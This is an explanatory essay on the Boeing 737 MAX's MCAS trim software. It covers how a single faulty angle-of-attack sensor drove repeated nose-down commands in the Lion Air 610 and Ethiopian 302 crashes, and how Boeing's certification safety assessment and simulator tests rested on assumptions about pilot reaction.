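# MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: automatic trim authority that pilots were not told about

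## What MCAS did and what controls the pilots had

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX airliner that could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting its horizontal tail, without a command from the pilots. It contributed to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the software's nose-down commands on each flight to a false reading from one sensor.

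Each cockpit had switches that could have stopped MCAS. Boeing relied on the pilots to detect and correct a failure of the system, although it had left MCAS out of their manuals. The cockpit controls are the starting point for determining who held authority over the tail and who was responsible for recovery when it moved wrongly.

### Pitch control on a 737

Two sets of surfaces on the tail raise and lower the nose. The elevators, along the rear edge, raise the nose when the pilot pulls the control column and lower it when the pilot pushes. The horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface in front of them, pivots as a whole. Its position determines how hard the pilot must push or pull on the column to hold the nose steady, and pilots call adjusting it stabilizer trim. The column needs no force when the aircraft is well trimmed, but the pilot must keep pushing or pulling when it is badly trimmed.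 US certification rules limit that force to 75 pounds for a short time with both hands, or 10 pounds for a long time.

A single electric motor drives the stabilizer. Pilots run it with switches on their control wheels (electric trim), and automatic systems run it too. Pilots can also move the stabilizer by hand with a trim wheel on either side of the stand between the seats. Both trim wheels turn whenever the stabilizer moves. Two cutout switches sit just behind the thrust levers. Setting either one to CUTOUT cuts power to the motor, which disables both electric and automatic trim and leaves the crew with only the hand-turned wheels.

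According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on Lion Air 610 by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation body, the stabilizer can move through 17.1 degrees, with 4.2 on the nose-down side of neutral and 12.9 on the nose-up side. A cockpit scale shows its position in one-degree units, with 0 at full nose-down and neutral at about 4.

### Why Boeing added MCAS, and how it worked

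The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), the new engines and their housings tended to lift the nose. Close to a stall and in hard maneuvers, this would have made the control column feel lighter than the rules permit, according to a review of the 737 MAX by the US aircraft regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020). Airliners do not normally fly in those conditions, but the rules still cover them.

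Boeing made some aerodynamic changes and also wrote MCAS as an extension of the Speed Trim System, existing 737 software that moves the stabilizer to help hold the speed the pilots have set. MCAS was designed to work against the pilot's pull. If the pilot pulled back in a tight turn, for example, MCAS would move the stabilizer nose-down, making the pull feel heavier, as the rules require. KNKT adds that Boeing wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that pilots would need no simulator training to switch to it.

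As Boeing delivered it, the logic ran as follows.

1. MCAS could act only in manual flight, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up.
2. It compared the angle of attack with a threshold that varied with Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound). The reading came from one sensor.
3. Above the threshold, it moved the stabilizer nose-down by an amount that depended on the angle of attack and the Mach number. The most it could command was 2.5 degrees at low speed, up from 0.6 in the original design, and 0.65 degrees at high speed.
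4. Once the angle of attack had fallen far enough, it returned the stabilizer to its earlier position.
5. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement at any time with electric trim. Doing so also reset MCAS, and if the reading was still high 5 seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS gave a new nose-down command.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one vane on each side of the nose, and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on a given flight, using the vane on its own side. The left computer ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated from flight to flight. Whether a faulty vane triggered MCAS could therefore depend on which computer was running it.

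When the sensor is accurate, MCAS removes its input after the maneuver ends and the angle of attack drops. If the vane is stuck at a high reading, the measured angle of attack never falls, so MCAS never restores the stabilizer. Each time the pilot uses electric trim, MCAS resets and can then command the nose down again. According to the FAA, a trim input of any duration was enough to cause this reset. KNKT traces the reset to the assumption that pilots who use the trim switches will keep trimming until the aircraft is completely back in trim.

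### Why pulling the column did not stop it

On earlier 737s, a pilot who pulls back on the column to raise a dropping nose also stops any electric nose-down trim. Switches connected to the column interrupt electric trim when the pilot moves the column away from neutral in the direction opposite to the trim. This column cutout is separate from the two cutout switches on the center stand. Pilots can trigger it without diagnosing the problem, because they only have to pull or push against the trim.

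MCAS could not work with that protection in place, because it had to move the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling back on the column. Boeing therefore modified the switching module for the first officer's column so that pulling back no longer interrupted nose-down trim while MCAS was active. The protection returned when the MCAS command ended.

The MCAS exception to the column cutout was easy to overlook. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019), from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia, described the crashed MAX's flight controls, including the column cutout, without mentioning the exception. A pilot with years on older 737s would have had even less reason to suspect one. Pulling back on the column still moved the elevators and could hold the nose up for a while, but the stabilizer kept moving and the column took more force to hold.

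### How fast and how far

KNKT calculates that MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds. That is 0.27 degrees a second, the same rate the FAA gives, so a full command of 2.5 degrees took a little over 9 seconds. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia reports a closely matching time for Ethiopian 302, on which the first automatic movement changed the trim from 4.60 to 2.1 units in 9.0 seconds.

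The pilots' electric trim appears to have been slower than MCAS. It has a high rate for flight with the flaps out and a low rate for flight with the flaps up. MCAS worked only with the flaps up, but it used the faster rate that the Speed Trim System has with the flaps down. In one input on Lion Air 610, 5 seconds of nose-up electric trim moved the stabilizer from 3.8 to 4.7 units, or about 0.18 degrees a second. This figure is approximate because the flaps had just begun to extend. At that rate, a pilot would have to hold the switch for about 14 seconds to undo 9 seconds of MCAS trim.

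Commands also added up, because each one moved the stabilizer by its full amount from wherever it was. Two commands of 2.5 degrees require 5.0 degrees of nose-down movement, but only 4.2 degrees are available from neutral. KNKT therefore concluded that two cycles without correction were enough to reach the nose-down limit.

That conclusion depends on the stabilizer's starting position. Ethiopian 302 was at 4.6 units when MCAS first acted, so two full commands would have run the stabilizer to its stop. Lion Air 610 started from 6.1 units, so two would have left it at 1.1, and it would have taken a third to reach the stop. I don't find that extra margin very reassuring, and the stop was not the only danger. KNKT found that the Lion Air captain had kept control by holding the trim above 5 units, well short of the limit.

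"Without correction" could mislead here, because MCAS repeated its command only after a pilot had used the trim switches. If neither pilot touched them, MCAS would have issued just one command, however long the false reading lasted. The dangerous response was therefore a press long enough to reset MCAS but too short to undo its trim. At the rough rate above, a one-second press recovered about 0.2 degrees, and 5 seconds later MCAS could command another 2.5 degrees of nose-down trim.

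### The ways out

KNKT identifies three things that a crew could have done to recover:

- stop making electric trim inputs, and so stop resetting MCAS;
- hold the electric trim switch long enough to bring the aircraft fully back into trim;
- use the cutout switches and trim with the hand-turned wheel.

Leaving the trim switches alone would have occurred only to someone who knew the reset logic. It meant carrying up to 2.5 degrees of mistrim on the column while refraining from the usual remedy for a heavy column. Trimming back fully is much closer to what pilots ordinarily do, and it kept the aircraft flyable, but with the false reading still present MCAS would act again 5 seconds later. Someone had to keep noticing and keep trimming. (Putting the flaps out would also have silenced MCAS, given its logic, though KNKT does not list this.)

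Only the cutout switches permanently stopped the cycle of MCAS commands. The day before the crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on flight 043 from Denpasar. That crew countered repeated commands with electric trim, then stopped them with the cutout switches. The switches also disabled electric trim, so pilots had to correct any remaining stabilizer mistrim by hand.

Pilots knew the cutout switches from the runaway stabilizer procedure, a memorized checklist for stabilizer movement that nobody has commanded. According to the NTSB, pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle (automatic engine control) if they are on, set the cutout switches to CUTOUT, and trim manually. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA (2018) issued an emergency directive that added a fuller version to the flight manual. In the version quoted by the trade magazine AVM, pilots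 first disengage the autopilot and control the nose with the column and electric trim. If the trim moves when they relax the column, they use the cutout switches, and if the runaway continues, they hold the trim wheel against its rotation and trim by hand. The order matters because electric trim can correct the mistrim only while the motor has power.

To use the procedure, a crew first had to recognize a runaway, in which the stabilizer typically moves continuously. KNKT points out that a false MCAS activation instead stopped after at most 2.5 degrees. The pilots' trim switches could also interrupt it, and the movement did not resume until 5 seconds after they released the switches. A turning trim wheel was not unusual either, because the Speed Trim System turns it during ordinary climbs. KNKT thinks crews who did not know about MCAS could have mistaken it for the Speed Trim System, although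 MCAS moved the stabilizer faster.

The FAA directive required crews to follow the procedure when uncommanded stabilizer movement occurred with any of nine other effects. These included a stick shaker (a motor that shakes the column to warn of a stall) running on one side only, warnings that the airspeed or altitude readings on the two sides differed, and an autopilot that would not engage. Most of these effects came from the bad sensor reading and would have appeared even if the stabilizer had not moved. Only the growing nose-down force on the column indicated a problem with the stabilizer.

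### Two senses of authority

"Authority" has two easily confused meanings in this case. To engineers, trim authority is how far a system can move the stabilizer. KNKT uses the word this way when it discusses the "maximum authority" of MCAS, as does the FAA, which made "MCAS trim authority" a safety issue in its review. In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, authority is the effective power to direct or stop what the aircraft does. Responsibility, by contrast, means being the person expected to secure a safe outcome and to answer for it. The training manual that KNKT cites gives the pilot in command both "authority and responsibility" for the operation and safety of the flight.

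The 2.5-degree figure understates MCAS's authority in the engineering sense because it limited only a single command. MCAS could issue any number of commands while the false reading lasted, and each started from where the last movement had left the stabilizer, so in practice MCAS could move the stabilizer through its full nose-down range. The FAA concluded that repeated commands produced a mistrim that crews could not counter with the elevators alone.

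Whether the pilots had authority in the human factors sense is harder to settle. The FAA notes that either pilot could override MCAS with electric trim and that the cutout switches would disable it. This is correct as a description of the wiring, and it is the best argument that the crew remained in command of the stabilizer. But the override lasted only while a pilot held the switch and for 5 seconds afterwards, the protection built into the column was off while MCAS moved the stabilizer, and the cutout switches helped only a crew that had worked out what was wrong. How much control the pilots had over the stabilizer in practice therefore depended heavily on what they knew about it, although they were responsible for the flight regardless.

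## What the safety assessment assumed about pilots

Years before either crash, Boeing had to predict in its safety assessment for certification how pilots would respond if MCAS moved the stabilizer by mistake. This prediction helped determine how reliable the system had to be. Boeing expected pilots to notice the movement and correct it with the trim controls within seconds, so it treated a false activation as a failure of moderate severity, for which one sensor was enough.

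### How a functional hazard assessment works

A functional hazard assessment classifies each possible failure of a system by how badly it would affect the aircraft and the people in it. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked incorrectly. They do this early in development so the answers can shape the design.

The guidance Boeing followed comes from two documents. Advisory Circular (AC) 25.1309-1A, which the FAA issued in 1988, has three classes of failure: minor, major and catastrophic. (An advisory circular describes a way of meeting a rule that the FAA accepts. Manufacturers may propose another.) ARP4761, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE, has four, and Boeing's assessment used four as well. KNKT summarizes them as follows:

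- **Minor:** a slight loss of safety margin or a slight increase in the crew's workload.
- **Major:** a significant loss of safety margin or a significant increase in workload.
- **Hazardous:** a large loss of safety margin, or so much workload or physical distress that nobody could rely on the crew to do its tasks accurately or completely.
- **Catastrophic:** the aircraft cannot continue safe flight and land.

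Each class limits the chance of a failure per hour of flight. In its analysis of MCAS, KNKT gives the limits as 1 in 100,000 for a major failure, 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one, and 1 in a billion for a catastrophic one. Elsewhere, KNKT gives 1 in 10 million for a major failure when describing the FAA's three-class scheme, which has no separate hazardous class.

The class also determines how much analysis the manufacturer must do. Hazardous and catastrophic failures require two further studies. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers start from the parts and work out how each could fail and what would follow. In a fault tree analysis, they start from the bad outcome and trace it back to every failure, or combination of failures, that could cause it. Engineers sometimes draw a fault tree for a major failure too, if the system is complex and has no redundancy, but the guidance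 does not require it.

For MCAS, the important distinction was between a "major" and a "hazardous" failure, which depends partly on whether the crew can cope. An engineer who starts by assuming that the crew will cope has therefore largely decided on "major" before examining the failure.

### The assumptions and their sources

Boeing told the NTSB that it assessed MCAS using four assumptions about pilots, the same ones it used for flight controls on all its models. Boeing based the assumptions on two US regulations, 14 CFR 25.671 (control systems in general) and 14 CFR 25.672 (systems that augment stability), and on AC 25-7C, the FAA's guide to flight testing.

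| What Boeing assumed | Rule or guidance behind it |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an uncommanded movement and can override it with the normal controls, without a specific procedure. | 14 CFR 25.671(c): pilots must be able to counter probable malfunctions readily. 14 CFR 25.672: the design must let them make the initial correction by switching the system off or by moving the controls in the normal sense. |
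| The correction takes no exceptional skill or strength. | 14 CFR 25.672, in nearly the same words. |
| Pilots act immediately to relieve the force on the controls, by retrimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions. | AC 25-7C, in nearly the same words. |
| Pilots follow the memorized procedures they have trained on. | The NTSB quotes no specific passage. AC 25.1309-1A lets manufacturers assume, on certain conditions, that pilots respond appropriately. |

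KNKT also records a more specific assumption about strength, that pilots could control the flight path with the column alone, without excessive short-term force. The 75-pound limit applies only to brief pulls, and under AC 25-7C such forces count as brief because the pilot is expected to trim them away immediately. Boeing's confidence in the column therefore depended on pilots trimming as expected.

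Section 25.672 requires the aircraft's design to permit a pilot of ordinary ability to make the initial correction. Boeing's assessment turned this requirement into an assumption that pilots would make the correction. A confused crew might never make it, even if the design permits it, and I think much of the later trouble with the assessment comes from overlooking this difference.

Boeing reasoned that pilots could counter a false activation with the elevators alone and then relieve the force with electric trim. It considered the cutout switches, which are part of the memorized runaway stabilizer procedure, available but not required. KNKT says it was incorrect to treat the switches as not required, citing the Denpasar flight. That may be slightly too strong, since electric trim had kept that aircraft under control until the crew used the switches. KNKT also objects that transition training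 for the MAX did not review the runaway stabilizer procedure.

### Three seconds

According to KNKT, Boeing followed FAA guidance in assuming that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within 3 seconds.

After the crashes, the FAA set up an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), traces the 3 seconds to FAA guidance for test pilots. Under that guidance, test pilots trying out a malfunction delay their correction to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need, usually 1 second to recognize the problem and 3 seconds to react.

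Manufacturers seem to have turned this test delay into a design assumption. A test pilot had to wait at least 4 seconds before responding, and designers assumed that an airline pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds. In that time MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees, which seemed little enough for a pilot to overcome.

The panel found no studies that supported either number. The 3-second figure goes back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The research the panel found points to longer times. In several FAA studies, general aviation pilots took many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognize and respond to malfunctions. Those results are weak evidence about airline crews, but a NASA study that the panel cites (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested working airline pilots. They also took substantially longer than the guidance allows,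 even when they expected the event. The guidance required a manufacturer to justify its recognition time only if it assumed less than 1 second, so Boeing did not have to justify the usual figure.

Certification also used a 3-second figure under 14 CFR 25.255, which requires an aircraft to remain controllable after its trim has run for 3 seconds at the normal rate. Boeing used the rate of the pilots' electric trim with the flaps up, 0.2 degrees a second, which gives 0.6 degrees of mistrim. Three seconds of MCAS would have given 0.81 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that Boeing did not use the faster MCAS rate, although a failure could have moved the stabilizer that fast.

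### From "major" to a single sensor

In 2019 Boeing explained to the NTSB why it had classed an uncommanded MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It had assumed that pilots would recognize the stabilizer movement from the trim wheel, the flight path or the force on the column, and that they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim. If the movement was continuous, Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabilizer.

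Boeing did not draw a fault tree for an uncommanded MCAS activation because the failure was classed as major, and that class did not require one. Boeing could have fed MCAS data from both angle-of-attack vanes, but according to KNKT the class did not require that either.

KNKT thinks the missing studies would have exposed the problem. A failure modes and effects analysis can identify single failures with significant effects, and a vane failure was one. I agree that either study would have documented the dependence on one vane, and a reviewer might then have questioned it. But the classification did more damage than the absence of the fault tree, because a fault tree tests a design against the limit for its class. A single vane probably met the limit for a major failure, as the failure rates below suggest.

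Another Boeing study, the single and multiple failure analysis, might have caught the weakness. It examined how faults in one system affect the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack vanes it considered only the worst case, in which one vane is lost and the other gives a false reading. Boeing judged this combination potentially catastrophic but improbable enough to meet the requirements. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS, because the worst case was already catastrophic. That reasoning overlooked a false reading from a single vane, which is far more likely than a double failure and which MCAS had made much more dangerous.

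The certification rules for modified aircraft encouraged the same oversight. Because the MAX was a derivative of an approved design, the review concentrated on what Boeing had changed and on whatever those changes affected. The vanes fit neither category, although they affected MCAS. The panel therefore recommended that reviews also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect the changed parts.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

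Boeing first designed MCAS for high speeds and limited each command to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the MAX's behavior near a stall at low speed was unacceptable. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the airflow is slower and the stabilizer must move farther to have the same effect. The new limit was 2.5 degrees at low speed and 0.65 at high speed.

Boeing kept the earlier classification for the whole range of speeds. According to KNKT, it rated a full activation at low speed as only minor, and the limit for the more severe high-speed case had barely changed. This reasoning is sensible for a single activation that a pilot promptly trims out.

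Raising MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees made the pilot's speed of response much more important. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have reached the original limit in 2.2 seconds, so a pilot who took 10 seconds to respond would have faced the same mistrim as one who took 3. With the 2.5-degree limit, the mistrim kept growing for about 9 seconds if the pilot did not respond. Boeing kept its assumption about reaction time when it raised the limit, although the lower limit was what had made that assumption fairly harmless.

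The assessment had a larger gap in its treatment of repeated activations. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed them during development and decided that several were no worse than one, because the pilots would trim out each movement before the next began. That is true if pilots do so, but the rating did not account for a crew that trimmed out only part of each movement.

Boeing updated some documents to reflect the larger limit and left others as they were. KNKT reports that Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment, revised a description of the flight control system and gave it to the FAA, and briefed the FAA's flight test staff. It did not update the stabilizer's system safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known about the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gives more detail:

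- The system safety assessment covered the software requirements only up to Revision C, which had values for high speed alone. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E.
- The certification plans and the preliminary system safety assessment did not describe the extension to low speed.

The panel saw no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C, yet KNKT describes a review in 2016. KNKT's account comes partly from a requirements document, so Boeing may have recorded the review's result there without including the reasoning in the safety assessment.

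FAA engineers had little opportunity to object to Boeing's assumptions. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make some certification decisions on its behalf. It at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organization, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design. The summary showed how Boeing had classified the hazard, but important assumptions behind that classification stayed in Boeing's internal papers.

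The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It thought fully informed FAA staff would have questioned using the stabilizer to change how the column felt, and would have found that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The panel reached this view after two crashes, but engineers could have found the second problem at the time by comparing the two control surfaces.

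### How often does a sensor fail?

KNKT works through an example to show what the choice of class meant. At the time of the Lion Air crash, airlines had about 250 MAX aircraft in service. KNKT assumes an average of 2,000 flight hours each:

250 aircraft × 2,000 hours = 500,000 flight hours

500,000 flight hours × 2 sensors = 1,000,000 sensor-hours

One sensor had failed, which has a rate of 1 in a million hours. That is a tenth of the limit for a major failure and ten times the limit for a hazardous one, so relying on a single sensor was acceptable only if a false activation was major rather than hazardous. KNKT notes that meeting the stricter limit generally means using two sensors. If two sensors fail independently, each once in a million hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in a trillion, which is well within that limit.

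The example mixes units, since the sensor failure rate is per sensor-hour and the limits are per flight hour. MCAS read one vane on each flight, so the rate is the same in both units for a fault that appears on that flight. But the computers alternated, so an unrepaired fault in either vane would reach MCAS by the next flight. Counting both vanes gives 1 failure in 500,000 flight hours, which is still between the two limits.

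A bigger weakness is that the rate comes from one event. If the true rate were 1 in 10 million, exactly the hazardous limit, the chance of seeing at least one failure in a million hours would still be about 10 percent, so a single failure cannot show that the vane missed that limit. It is stronger evidence that the vane met the looser limit of 1 in 100,000, because at that rate one would expect ten failures, and seeing one or none would be very unlikely. KNKT also chose its period because it ended in a crash, which makes the rate look higher than it may have been. Finally, the Lion Air vane failed because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. That is just as dangerous for passengers, but it makes the event a poor measure of how often the part fails by itself.

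Boeing reported 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s during or shortly after takeoff in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours. Most were due to angle-of-attack failures. The rate was about 1 in 9.6 million flight hours, roughly a nineteenth of the MAX rate calculated the same way. Elsewhere KNKT counts 27 activations, which makes little difference to the rate.

But the two rates count different things. KNKT's example counts a sensor failure on a small new fleet. Boeing's record counts stick-shaker warnings around takeoff that were reported to the company, across all generations of the 737. It includes a few warnings with other causes, but it omits sensor failures that did not set off the stick shaker, happened later in a flight or went unreported, so it probably understates how often vanes fail.

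Boeing could fairly have argued from this record that one vane came close to meeting even the hazardous limit. KNKT argues that 25 events should have led Boeing to foresee a vane failure and assess it. They can both be right, because the events were rare but well known. Nearly all of these flights, however, were on aircraft without MCAS, where a false reading triggered warnings but did not move the stabilizer, so the crews' success in landing them did not show that a crew could also manage MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had nonetheless carried over its assumptions about how crews respond to a false reading, without formally validating them for the MAX.

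Both rates are far above the catastrophic limit of once in a billion hours. If false activations occurred once in a million hours, crews could fail to recover from at most 1 in 1,000 of them before crashes exceeded that limit. At the lower stick-shaker rate, they could fail about 1 time in 100. Boeing's assessment did not estimate how often crews would fail, and the rules did not require it to. KNKT notes that the probability analysis leaves out human error, even though manufacturers often rely on the crew to contain a failure. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that crews never fail. Three crews encountered the fault, and two lost their aircraft. Three is a tiny sample, but that result would be very unlikely if crews failed only 1 time in 100.

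The *Commercial Airplane Certification Process Study*, a joint study by the FAA and the industry, noted in 2002 that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. Boeing therefore could not have looked up the probability of pilot error with MCAS, but it could still have asked how high that probability would have to be before "major" became the wrong hazard class.

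Boeing classified one case as hazardous, a false activation in the operational flight envelope, which extends beyond normal flight to maneuvers such as a steep, tightening turn. Because aircraft seldom fly that way, Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by 1 in 1,000, the assumed chance of being in that part of the envelope, to reach the required 1 in 10 million per flight hour. This allowed the system itself to fail once in 10,000 hours, a less strict limit than the one for a major failure. The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered this a nonstandard use of the 1-in-1,000 figure, which in its view is meant for selecting flight tests.

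### Boeing's defense

Boeing responds to much of this by saying it followed the accepted guidance, and the investigators largely agree. KNKT describes the assumptions about pilots as industry standards that both Boeing and the FAA used. It lists them first among the factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, but acknowledges that they were consistent with the guidelines of the time. It also accepts that, given those assumptions, the single sensor met all certification requirements. The FAA had published the 3-second figure, so it is hard to blame Boeing alone for it.

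I find the defense convincing for the individual assumptions, but much less convincing for how heavily Boeing relied on them. With MCAS, Boeing turned to pilot action first. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had departed from its own instructions for safe design, which called for engineers to consider eliminating a hazard, or reducing it through design features or warnings, before making pilot action the main protection.

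The FAA's permission to rely on pilots also came with a condition. As the NTSB reads AC 25.1309-1A, a manufacturer may assume an appropriate response partly because it has shown that its controls and warnings minimize crew errors. Boeing relied on the permission without fully meeting this condition. It had not evaluated how the other warnings that came with a false angle-of-attack reading would affect a crew's ability to recognize the stabilizer movement and choose the right procedure. The FAA shares the fault because its guidance gave manufacturers no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once.

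## What simulator tests covered and left out

Boeing's test pilots flew false MCAS activations in a simulator, and Boeing used their ratings, along with written assumptions, to set the hazard classes, including the "major" rating. The tests helped show whether a pilot who knew that the stabilizer was moving could recover, but they gave little evidence about whether an airline crew would notice the movement amid the other effects of a failed sensor.

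### Boeing's development tests

Boeing's coordination sheets, internal documents that set out the requirements for MCAS, contain the fullest record of the tests. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) printed two of them, from March 2016 and June 2018, in a hearing record. Both refer to simulator sessions on 31 October and 6 November 2012. Boeing's pilots flew a motion simulator there at the most critical combinations of weight and balance and rated the severity of each failure.

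Engineers simulated a false activation by moving the stabilizer directly, at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. According to the NTSB, the pilots' cues were the trim wheel turning, the column becoming heavier, and the nose going down.

Pilots faced unintended stabilizer movement in two situations. One was a wind-up turn, a steep turn that the pilot keeps tightening. In the other, the stabilizer moved in level flight at the maximum operating speed, and the pilot recovered only after the aircraft had accelerated to the top speed for flight-test dives. Engineers set the movement at either the MCAS limit or 0.81 degrees, which is how far MCAS moves the stabilizer in 3 seconds. In some wind-up turns, they instead let the stabilizer keep moving until the pilot used the cutout switches. In 2016, Boeing added a check of the larger stabilizer movement it was giving MCAS at low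 speed.

| Situation | Stabilizer movement | Pilots' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wind-up turn | 0.65 degrees | Major |
| Wind-up turn | 0.81 degrees | Hazardous |
| Level flight, late recovery | 0.65 degrees | Major |
| Level flight, late recovery | 0.81 degrees | Major in some cases, hazardous in others |
| Wind-up turn | Until cutout, after about 4 seconds | Hazardous |
| Wind-up turn | Until cutout, after more than 10 seconds | Catastrophic |
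| Low speed (2016 check) | 3 degrees | Minor |

The mixed ratings in level flight deserved more attention than they got, because that case represented normal flight, where a hazardous rating would have required Boeing to do the further studies it skipped. The rating fell to major if the pilot began to recover 3 seconds after the overspeed warning. Boeing's engineers argued that waiting until dive speed was harsher than a real failure would be, which is plausible. They wrote that future simulator sessions would verify this. The same sentence was still in the June 2018 sheet, more than a year after airlines had begun flying the MAX, so Boeing either had not run the check or had not updated the sheet.

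### Whether anyone flew the full movement

Indonesia's KNKT and the American NTSB differ on how much MCAS movement Boeing's pilots experienced in the simulator. According to KNKT, the pilots tested only 0.6 degrees of movement, the limit in the original design. The NTSB reports that pilots reevaluated the hazards in the motion simulator after Boeing revised MCAS in March 2016, and that the hazard class did not change.

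Boeing's coordination sheet of 30 March 2016 supports the NTSB. Boeing engineers wrote in it that pilots had evaluated an uncommanded movement of 3 degrees at low speed, more than the final limit of 2.5 degrees. KNKT's figure roughly fits the 2012 runs to the MCAS limit, but it leaves out the 3-second runs and the 2016 check.

The 2016 check is still weak evidence. Boeing described it in one sentence, without giving the number of pilots, the exact speed or when they began to correct. MCAS takes about 11 seconds to move the stabilizer 3 degrees. In slides prepared for the FAA in December 2018, Boeing explained that in its assessments MCAS ran to its full authority "and beyond" before the pilot acted to recover. The pilots who rated the 3-degree movement as minor had therefore probably waited for it to finish. The check was a fair test of whether the elevators were strong enough, but it didn't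 test how soon a pilot would have noticed the movement.

### The missing sensor failure

Boeing told the NTSB that it was evaluating how pilots respond to a false activation, whatever the cause. This made some sense, because several faults could move the stabilizer, and moving it directly let engineers repeat the same movement for each pilot. The force on the column at a given speed depends on the stabilizer's position, so the cause doesn't matter when judging that force.

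How easily a crew recognizes unintended stabilizer movement depends heavily on its cause. With a false vane reading, a crew would already be dealing with an apparent stall and unreliable instruments when MCAS first moved the stabilizer. Boeing's pilots had no other alerts or faults to deal with in the simulator.

In slides published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing acknowledged that engineers had simulated single MCAS activations, but not combinations of failures or their combined effects in the cockpit.

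The single and multiple failure analysis could have filled the gap, because simulator testing was one of its six steps. Boeing's engineers identified a false reading from one vane as a possible case but left it out because they judged that cases of false air data on one or both sides covered it. Boeing conceded in the slides that the engineers should have cited the double vane failure as the covering case instead. But Boeing had not tested that failure in the simulator either, and had accepted it as extremely improbable.

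### Why repeated activation seemed no worse than one

On 13 June 2016, a Boeing test pilot flying a low-speed maneuver found MCAS working against his attempts to trim the aircraft. An engineer who looked at the flight data called the behavior "ratchiness" and recommended that Boeing examine it through its system for tracking aircraft problems. Six months earlier, the same engineer had asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traces the discussion that followed through internal emails.

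One engineer asked on 15 June what would happen if the angle-of-attack reading was faulty. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. That might be true of a fault the computer could detect, but MCAS read only one vane and could not distinguish a believable false reading from a true one. On 20 June another engineer identified the real danger, writing that the matter was probably not about safety, except that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim".

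A review meeting on 22 June settled both questions. MCAS had been cancelling the pilot's trim inputs near the stall, so the group decided to raise the angle of attack at which it activated. The group also concluded that a false high reading would set off other systems such as the stick shaker, that MCAS was minor in comparison, and that no redesign was needed. It decided against additional flight testing. A pilot flew a simulator session on 30 June to validate the changes, including the higher threshold. The higher threshold dealt with the test pilot's complaint, but it offers little protection against a vane that reads 20 degrees too high, as the one on Lion Air 610 did.

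Boeing later told the committee that its experts had expected crews to manage repeated activation with well-understood piloting techniques. That depended on crews trimming out each movement completely, and a pilot had just reported trouble trimming against MCAS, though in a maneuver where it was supposed to act. The group also worried less about MCAS because of the stick shaker, but the noise and the apparent stall could just as well keep a crew from noticing the trim. A simulator run with a false vane reading would have tested both points in an afternoon. Boeing's slides for the FAA cite a 22 June email as the record of the judgment, which never entered the formal certification documents.

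### The response that took more than 10 seconds

The best-known result from Boeing's tests comes from wind-up turns in which the stabilizer kept moving until the pilot stopped it. On 1 November 2012, the day after the first simulator session, a Boeing engineer wrote to two test pilots about these turns. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, one pilot recognized the runaway and reacted in about 4 seconds, helped by "teamwork". The other took more than 10 seconds to use the cutout switches, with less teamwork in trimming the nose up by hand, and found the condition "catastrophic".

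The engineer asked whether trained pilots would respond quickly enough to justify a hazardous rating, or whether Boeing should assume some would not and "step up to catastrophic." According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the faster pilot replied that the question needed more analysis. Boeing kept the hazardous rating.

In the coordination sheets, these results became a "typical reaction time" of about 4 seconds and a "slow reaction time scenario" of more than 10 seconds. If the first figure rests on one of two pilots, that is too little evidence to call it "typical". The session of 6 November may have added more runs, but the sheets don't give the number of pilots or runs.

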